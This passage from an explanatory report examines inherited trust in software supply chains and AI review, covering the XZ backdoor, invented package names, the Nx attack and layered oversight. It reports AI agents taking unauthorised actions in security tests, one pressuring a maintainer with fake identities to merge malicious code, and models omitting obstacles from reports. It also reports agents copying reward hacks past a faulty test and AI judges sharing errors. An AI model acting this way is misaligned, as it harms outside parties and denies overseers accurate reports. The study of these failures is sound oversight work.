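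A report can also be accurate but leave out something important. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in alignment tests, two new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

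A missing file can change which method an analysis uses. Suppose an agent working for the farming cooperative can't open last year's harvest records. It can't compare how much each group of farms changed over time, so it compares this year's harvests and adjusts for differences between the farms. The method is defensible, and the code runs without errors. If the agent's summary doesn't mention the missing file, the analyst will approve the method without knowing there was another option.

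## What do software supply-chain incidents show about inherited trust?

The lawyers at K&L Gates relied on a check that nobody at Ellis George had made. Programmers routinely rely on other people's checks, because almost every program includes code that its own authors didn't write. Suppose the billing agent installs a package, a bundle of reusable code, instead of writing its own date function. That package depends on two others, which depend on more. When the engineer approves the one install command, she accepts the work of dozens of people she has never heard of. Those packages, and the people and services that write and deliver them, form a software supply chain.

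Inherited trust means accepting something because someone else has already accepted it. It is usually reasonable, since engineers don't have time to read every line of every package they use. It leads to trust errors when nobody made the earlier check, or when that check didn't cover what matters. Supply-chain incidents are useful for studying this because the code, the approvals and even the emails are often public, so investigators can trace how one bad acceptance passed from person to person.

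### XZ Utils and two years of good work

Many Linux systems use XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. In February 2024, a new release contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. AI had no known part in the attack.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the attacker got that far. Lasse Collin, who helped design the file format in the 2000s, maintained the project. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. The next spring, other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over control. Collin replied that this was "an unpaid hobby project" and that his health had limited what he could do. By the end of June 2022, he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change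 the code directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that tested XZ.

The early changes look harmless even in hindsight, so Collin made no trust error in accepting them. His mistake was to take them as evidence of how Jia Tan would behave with more power. The earlier application of Bayes' rule to an agent's successes and failures assumed that past outputs are a fair sample of future ones. An attacker chooses which work to do well, so two years of good changes were very weak evidence of what the malicious release would contain. Approvals compounded in the strict sense, since each made the next easier to get, although for most of that time the code contained no error to catch.

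### What a signature proves

Most people get XZ from a Linux distribution, which assembles thousands of packages into a complete operating system. Mueller (2024), the packager who added the bad release to the openSUSE distribution, describes in *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor* how openSUSE came to accept it. Each XZ release carries a digital signature, and openSUSE keeps a list of the signing keys it trusts. When the key changed, openSUSE confirmed that the project had a new maintainer with the right to publish releases. Few other people had vouched for the new key, which could have raised an alarm, but the previous maintainer had signed it, and "that was sufficient for us".

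Tukaani's *XZ backdoor*, on the project's own site, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor. The signature was genuine, but it only showed who made the release. To judge whether that person was honest, openSUSE relied on Collin, who had decided to trust Jia Tan while overworked and under pressure from accounts that were probably fake. Any other distribution that accepted the new key for the same reason was also relying on Collin's decision, so its check added little to openSUSE's.

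The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program for logging in to Linux computers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's code directly, but several distributions had modified it to work with another component that did. Mueller blames the distributions, because their modifications didn't get the scrutiny that OpenSSH's own developers would probably have given them. Someone who trusted OpenSSH because its developers were careful was therefore also trusting XZ, which those developers had never chosen to use.

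### Half a second

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on some of his test systems were using too much processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He is not a security researcher, and he first suspected that someone had tampered with one distribution's copy of xz. He published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the first bad release. By then, the backdoor had reached development versions of Debian, a test version of Fedora and openSUSE's Tumbleweed, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

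Others had seen symptoms before Freund did. According to the *Timeline*, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors in XZ on March 4. Jia Tan published a supposed fix four days later, then a new release that removed the symptom and kept the backdoor. People normally report faults to the maintainer, so the warnings went to the person who had caused the fault. An engineer who asks her coding agent why the monthly totals don't match has a milder version of this problem, since the agent that wrote the date function also explains the mismatch.

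Checks also failed, according to Mueller, because reviewers had no reason to look for suspicious changes in a project they trusted. Before the disclosure, openSUSE's security team received a hint that something was odd about the new releases, and they quickly found suspicious changes that anyone could have seen for weeks. Without the hint, Mueller writes, they would easily have disregarded the small oddity in the code.

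The clean-up was much larger than the error. openSUSE had used the suspect XZ release to unpack the source code of its compiler, the program that builds all its other software. Mueller's team couldn't rule out that the compiler was compromised, so they threw away every package built with it and rebuilt them all from a safe backup. This took hours of computing but little human work, because openSUSE regularly rehearses such a rebuild. One accepted error had made thousands of sound outputs doubtful, and counting errors would miss this form of compounding.

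### Packages that don't exist

AI models that write code sometimes tell people to install packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails and the user looks for the right name. But someone can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, so that the installation succeeds. A user who takes the package's presence in a public registry as a sign of quality is relying on a check that nobody made. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, accept uploads from anyone with an email address and do not review newcomers' first packages.

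Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code in two programming languages, then checked the packages named in the code against lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

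Many of these errors recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each ten times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back all ten times, and for 39% it never did. A developer who checks a suggestion by asking the same model again will often get the same wrong answer, and may take the repetition as confirmation.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model was no longer much worse than the rest, but small models still can be. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and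 found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named, or 11.5% if they could look up package information first. Churilov did not test models as agents, which can search a registry before they answer, or the strongest models of late 2026, which came out after the tests. Both differences probably lower the rate in current work, but nobody has shown by how much.

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names appeared in a registry within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented names, roughly five in every 10,000 package mentions pointed, by the end of that period, to a package that someone had created after a model invented its name. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages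 that the registries had since removed.

Checking that a package exists is a poor defence against this. The check catches most invented names, but only because they are unregistered, and those would have failed anyway. Only registered names can do harm, and they pass the check. Asking a second model may not help either, since all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names.

Checks can also reject good code. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with out-of-date lists and treated some correct code as wrong, because a package and the module inside it can have different names. Correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A company that blocked packages using those lists would also have made errors of under-trust.

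There is some evidence that people install packages whose names AI models invented. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a test by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a package that did not exist and published a harmless one under that name. It got 30,000 downloads in three months. The count doesn't show how many came from people following a model's advice. But Spracklen and colleagues report that other projects came to depend on the package, so anyone who installed those projects got it too, even if they had never seen the model's suggestion.

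### Nx: four hours with a stolen token

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building large software projects. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, explains that the attackers had stolen a publishing token, which npm uses like a password to check that a new version comes from the project. npm accepted the versions because the token was valid, and developers' computers installed them because they came from npm under a familiar name. As with XZ, the checks established where the software came from, and everyone further along took that as a sign that it was safe.

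The malicious versions searched people's computers for passwords and keys, then posted what they found in public repositories. According to Strumpflohner, the attackers were publishing these versions for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says they stayed available for just over five. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, report that Nx is normally downloaded 4.6 million times a week. If downloads were spread evenly, there would be about 110,000 in any four hours, though many of those would have been older, safe versions. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts over 1,400 public repositories that held stolen data.

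The malware exploited developers' trust in their own tools by using AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini, to help look for sensitive files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* also estimates that Claude Code wrote a code contribution made in the days before the attack. Even if it did, that doesn't show that anyone reviewed the contribution less carefully because an AI system had written it.

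It is less clear who first noticed the Nx attack than it is in Freund's case. Gooding and colleagues credit an AI scanner sold by their employer, the security company Socket, which has an interest in the claim. Discovery took hours for Nx and weeks for XZ, probably because the Nx malware left its results in public view, while the signs of the XZ backdoor, such as memory errors and slow logins, could pass for ordinary bugs. A wrong date function is closer to the XZ backdoor because it shows few signs of a problem, even though nobody is trying to hide it.

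The Nx team removed the packages and cancelled the token. That stopped further installations, but strangers still had the passwords they had already copied. Correcting this kind of harm later limits how many people it affects but does little for those already affected.

### A test environment that wasn't sealed

Attackers caused both of those incidents on purpose, but the next example began with an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet.

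This is a looser kind of supply chain, because the partner supplied a test environment instead of a package, but the pattern of trust is similar. Everything that followed depended on the environment being sealed, and the model's instructions repeated that assumption as fact. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that its released models carry, as is standard for tests of hacking ability. That is reasonable in a sealed environment but much riskier on the open internet.

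Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and announced three incidents in July 2026. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

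The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, far longer than the XZ backdoor. The first search missed it because it relied on a mistaken belief about which tests could reach the internet, the same sort of mistake that had made the tests go wrong. The lawyers in *Lacey* made a comparable error when they removed only the two citations that the special master had asked about. The later, much larger scan is better evidence that the search is now complete, but Anthropic conducted it on its own models, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged.

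### The maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but a person further along the chain stopped the worst attempt. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

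The pressure resembled what Collin had faced, but the outcome was different. One likely reason is that Jia Tan had spent two years doing useful work, while all of the unauthorised activity in AISI's tests happened within four days. The maintainer had no long record to rely on and had to judge the code itself. People also tend to read a stranger's contribution more sceptically than the hundredth permission prompt of the day. An agent that had first contributed good code for a year might have met less resistance, and an agent can build that kind of record in many projects at once, though nobody has reported such a case.

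AISI writes that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its staff learned of the activity on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and they shut down the tests within about an hour.

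AISI had also relied on an earlier decision of its own. It had given agents open internet access so they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The decision may well have been right originally, but it became wrong as the agents changed, and each time AISI reused the old settings in a new test, it accepted the decision again without reconsidering it. An engineer who wrote a rule last year that lets an agent run certain commands without asking is in much the same position.

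The agents did such things in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this is not the rate in ordinary work. AISI had switched off safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In simulated follow-up tests reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), several other models attempted similar attacks.

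### Why incidents give no error rate

People hear about a supply-chain failure when it spreads far enough to matter and somebody finds it. Maintainers routinely reject bad code, and almost nobody reports it. We know about the maintainer in AISI's case only because AISI was investigating its own agents. Undiscovered errors are missing too. A collection of incidents can therefore show that a single acceptance may reach thousands of people, but it can't show how often acceptances go wrong.

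The number of compromised packages doesn't measure a person's risk, which depends on which packages they install and when. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) reports that three attacks, including the one on Nx, compromised more than 500 npm packages. That is around one in 8,000 of the about 4.2 million names registered on npm. But a few hours of a compromised Nx could matter more than years of a compromised package that nobody uses.

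Attacks may also be a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. An attacker hides the fault and picks a target that many others depend on, so an attack probably survives checks better and does more harm than an average bug. But security companies look for malware, and no comparable industry looks for ordinary errors such as invoices dated to the wrong month. Mueller compares XZ with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. Heartbleed was an accidental programming error, and it had spread across the internet for about two years before anyone reported it. So inherited trust can spread accidents as well as attacks, though one famous accident can't show how typical it is.

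The studies of invented package names avoid part of this problem because they count all the names the models produced, including the correct ones. This gives an error rate for the first link, the model's suggestion. Measuring the later links would require recording how often developers install a suggested package without checking it, and how often developers of projects that depend on theirs do the same.

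## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

Suppose the billing company asks a second engineer to review everything the first one approves, and each of them misses 10% of the agent's errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If the second engineer misses exactly what the first one missed, 10% get past both, the same as with one reviewer. Between these two cases, the more dependent the checks are, the more errors get through.

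### What dependence does to the arithmetic

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis* (Sandia National Labs, 1983), a guide to estimating human error in nuclear power plants, gives formulas for the chance that a second person fails when the first has failed. An analyst judges how strongly the two tasks depend on each other, picks one of five levels, and uses the formula for that level. In the table, N is the miss rate of each reviewer working alone.

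| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Errors past both if N is 10% | Errors past both if N is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

Under the formulas for low, moderate and high dependence, the second reviewer automatically repeats the first one's miss in 1 out of 20, 1 out of 7 or 1 out of 2 cases, and checks independently in the rest. These fractions are conventions, and the analyst must judge which level fits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a method for determining how one person's failure changes the situation in which the next person acts.

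Dependence between reviewers increases missed errors by the largest factor when the reviewers are careful. If each reviewer misses 1% of errors, about six times as many errors get past both under low dependence as under independence. If each misses 10%, only about one and a half times as many do. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so even two independent testers with that miss rate would both miss about 75% of them.

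If 5% of the agent's outputs are wrong and a single reviewer misses 10% of errors, the fifty-step billing job has a 78% chance of finishing with no uncaught errors. Adding an equally good second reviewer raises that chance to 98% if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but only to 87% if they are highly dependent.

Anthropic's results also give a rough idea of how often people and an AI reviewer miss the same commands. The testers caught 14% of all the dangerous commands but only six of the 116 (5%) that the classifier had let through, so those commands were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

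### Do two people catch more than one?

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the same kind of simulated flight display as in their earlier experiment. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other did multiplication problems, and both had to watch the instruments. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did no better on either measure than students working alone.

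If two students each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss fewer than 10%. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but not necessarily a small one. The multiplication problems may have distracted the second student, but second reviewers usually have other work too. Teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but didn't help them notice unannounced events. An on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made no difference.

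Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses in a simulated emergency caught more planted errors than one, but still missed many. A second person can help, but often by much less than if the two people's errors were independent.

### Effort, deference and shared information

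People may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports an experiment in which people watched for automation failures alone or shared the job. Those who shared it and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both members' findings combined, these teams did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as carefully as those working alone, and the teams did better.

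A second person can still help even if both people put in less effort. If someone working alone would find 60% of failures, two people who each find 45% independently would find about 70% between them. The teams in the experiment did no better than people working alone, so their members probably also missed many of the same failures, unless people working alone already found nearly all of them.

A second reviewer can also work hard but still defer to the first verdict. If the first engineer has marked the date function "approved, no issues", her colleague may read it looking for reasons to agree. Something similar can happen if one nurse tells another what dose to expect before asking for a check. *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), an observational study of children in hospital, found that most nurses did the double-checks their hospitals required,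 but rarely independently. Checks that weren't independent made little difference to the number or severity of errors. Errors were rarer and milder when nurses double-checked when it wasn't required, though those nurses may have been more careful anyway.

Shared information causes a different problem, which neither more effort nor hiding the first reviewer's verdict can solve. If someone wrongly recorded in the notes that the old billing system stored universal time, two diligent engineers working separately will both check the date function against those notes and approve it.

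A company could find out which of these causes matters by planting errors and changing one thing at a time. If reviewers caught more errors when they knew they would be scored individually, lack of effort was part of the problem. If they caught more when they couldn't see the first reviewer's verdict, deference was part of it. If neither change helped, the company could give the second reviewer a different source, such as reports from the old system.

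### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

An AI reviewer can read every step, and a company can run several for less than the cost of a second engineer. But AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Some of that agreement is to be expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

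Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others without an answer key. Judges that had chosen a wrong answer marked it right when another model gave it, so they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions that they had failed themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, likewise found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

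Newer models still fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote among the models could not have produced the right answer to those problems. But a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result, and a model that can't solve a problem may still notice that someone else's solution is wrong.

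Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In a smaller test of 15 models, Chen found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.

Adding more judges has limited value when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

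k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.39 in the main test, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

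By the same formula, human annotators provided between four and six independent votes. The comparison favours people, though, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 annotators. Some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

These newer studies measured shared errors, not favouritism, so they provide more direct evidence for the finding that models make similar errors than for the finding that judges prefer similar models.

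### Is a different reviewer better than a more accurate one?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps answer this. If two reviewers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share of errors that get past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independent reviewers would miss, and the second is how much dependence adds to that. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the handbook's low, moderate and high levels of dependence correspond to correlations of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5.

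Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

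If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2% of errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each reviewer's miss rate instead reduces it to 2.0%. A company should therefore be wary of giving up much accuracy to get a reviewer from a different model family. However, the models in the experiment judged short claims, and the correlation could be higher when one model reviews work that another has written to look convincing. The same problem affects debate and other schemes in which AI models judge each other's work.

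Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the second claim, they are both wrong without contradicting themselves or each other, and the check finds nothing. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two reviewers are reliable.

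### When detailed records make AI overseers reject correct work

A second reviewer can also add errors of under-trust by rejecting correct work. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct outputs, and either can send work back, together they send back 19% of correct outputs. That share is smaller if they tend to wrongly reject the same outputs.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI overseers respond to a record of the work they are checking. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or violated exactly one, and the customer reviews shown to the overseer always revealed any violation. Five models acted as overseers and made 4,551 usable judgments. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same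 but varied the record, from none at all to a step-by-step account of how each requirement had supposedly been verified.

Overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the record contained, so a confident record did not make them careless. But when the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, the share of good recommendations that overseers rejected rose from 39% without a record to 60% with a detailed one. Three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. The worst, a Qwen model, went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%, and was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

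In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's output stated that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated these statements and reduced wrongful rejections in all five models, but in the open-weight models, wrongful rejections still rose as the record became more detailed. Those models sometimes treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

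A detailed record is easier to justify when the work is often wrong. Chen and colleagues calculate that when good and bad recommendations are equally common, the record is worth having only if missing an error is about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a good recommendation. If only 5% of the work is wrong, there are 19 good outputs for each bad one, so a missed error would have to be about 285 times as harmful.

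These errors were in plain view, and catch rates were already near their maximum. A record of how an agent converted dates might help an overseer find the time-zone error, which isn't visible in the finished invoices. The experiment had no human overseers, so people may respond differently.

### Does AI help make people's errors more alike?

If everyone on a committee uses the same AI system, they might all repeat its mistakes. An experiment on cancer diagnosis found that whether this happens depends on when people get AI help and how they use it. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees learned to tell malignant from benign nodules on lung scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI help during training, during the 30 test cases, during both or during neither. The AI diagnosed 25 of the 30 test cases correctly.

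The researchers then calculated how committees of three trainees from the same group would have done by majority vote, and how they would have done if their errors had been independent. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| AI help | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
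| Test cases only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during the test cases made trainees' errors less alike. Committees of these trainees were about seven percentage points more accurate than the average trainee, compared with less than three points in the groups that diagnosed the cases without AI. Trainees who had AI help only during training became more accurate, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of the accuracy expected if errors were independent, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who had no help at all. He and colleagues suggest that the training led trainees to approach cases more uniformly.

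The benefit during the test cases probably depended on trainees' willingness to disagree with the AI. They overrode about two-thirds of its wrong diagnoses. If they had copied it every time, they would all have got the same five cases wrong, and a committee would have scored 83%, the same as one person. Committees of trainees who had help in both phases scored higher. People who follow wrong advice 80% of the time, as Shaw and Nave's participants did, would be much more likely to share the AI's errors.

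The effect also continued after the AI help ended. In a second experiment with 240 trainees, some had AI help for the first 15 cases and none for the next 15. On those later cases, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had help. Their committees fell 2.6 points short of what independent errors would give, compared with 5.2 points for committees of trainees who never had help. All these committees were hypothetical, and their members had worked separately. A real committee could lose some of the benefit if its members deferred to whoever spoke first.

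### When a rejected error still spreads

An error can do harm even after a reviewer rejects it, because AI agents that work in teams can see each other's rejected work and copy it. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but they could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

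Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teams may have differed in other ways, but an experiment that controlled the record found a similar effect. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for the model used in most of the experiments. The rate was 44% even without an accepted cheat because telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led many to cheat.

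This is compounding in the strict sense, and the approval was an important cause. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The rate stayed high, perhaps because agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who saw these cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Some of them might have cheated without seeing an example, so the 34% isn't all due to copying. Even when a reviewer catches nearly every error, the record of those errors can show the next agent how to repeat them.

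Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work, where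 honest solutions usually pass.

### When is another reviewer worth the time?

A second reviewer's value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses she catches, which may be far fewer than her overall catch rate suggests. To measure this, a company could plant errors, mix the ones the first reviewer approves with correct outputs, and give them all to the second reviewer. It could also count how many of the correct outputs she sends back.

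A second reviewer needs enough skill to find what the first one missed. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) is a randomised trial using simulated drug rounds, in which independent double-checks helped experienced nurses detect more errors but didn't help early-career nurses. The second reviewer should also reach her own verdict before seeing the first one, and know that someone will look at her results separately from the first reviewer's.

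A second reviewer with different evidence can be more useful than one with greater skill. Another expert who checks the date function against the same mistaken notes will probably approve it. A junior colleague who runs last February's invoices through it and compares the totals with the old system's reports has a good chance of finding the error. If she does, the company should remove the function from the agent's working files or clearly label it as faulty and explain why, so that later steps don't copy it.

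In the nursing trial, independent double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. At that rate, a second review of all fifty steps in the billing job would take more than four hours. That is probably too long to spend checking steps that rename files, but five minutes is worth spending before a command that deletes the old database.

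## Can layers of AI-assisted review keep errors out?

A second engineer who reviews the billing job still has to read the code. Scalable oversight is meant to spare her most of that reading. One AI system could review the date function, another could criticise the review, and the engineer could judge only the criticism. Ideally, each judgment is easier than the one below it. Checking a solution is usually easier than writing one, and checking a specific objection may be easier still, because the objection shows where to look.

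*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second replies that a library the function uses behaves differently than the first assumed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs another version. A person can quickly settle the dispute by looking up the version, without having read the change.

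### What reaches the person at the top

This works only if the critic raises the right objection. If the AI reviewer passes the date function without comment, the engineer has no criticism to judge. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of errors and the engineer upholds 90% of the valid flags. Together they catch 72% of errors. If another AI layer screens the flags first and keeps 90% of the valid ones, the share caught falls to about 65%. A second reviewer who reads the code can catch errors the first one missed, but a reviewer who reads only the first one's report can't.

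For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI systems. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The work took 469 hours, about nine and a half minutes per criticism, so even experts can't always judge a critique quickly.

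A single AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had raised. Another human did no better (25.8%), and the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper. Still, an editor who read only the AI's review would see mostly good criticisms and could not tell how many others it had missed. Adding AI reviewers would help less than adding human ones, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

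Errors can also get past people who see a fuller record of the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that mattered. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

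### Does each level of critique raise accuracy?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea directly with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. In the first part, people judged only other people's work. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others saw two of those answers with the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two critiques, and at the third, two critiques of those critiques.

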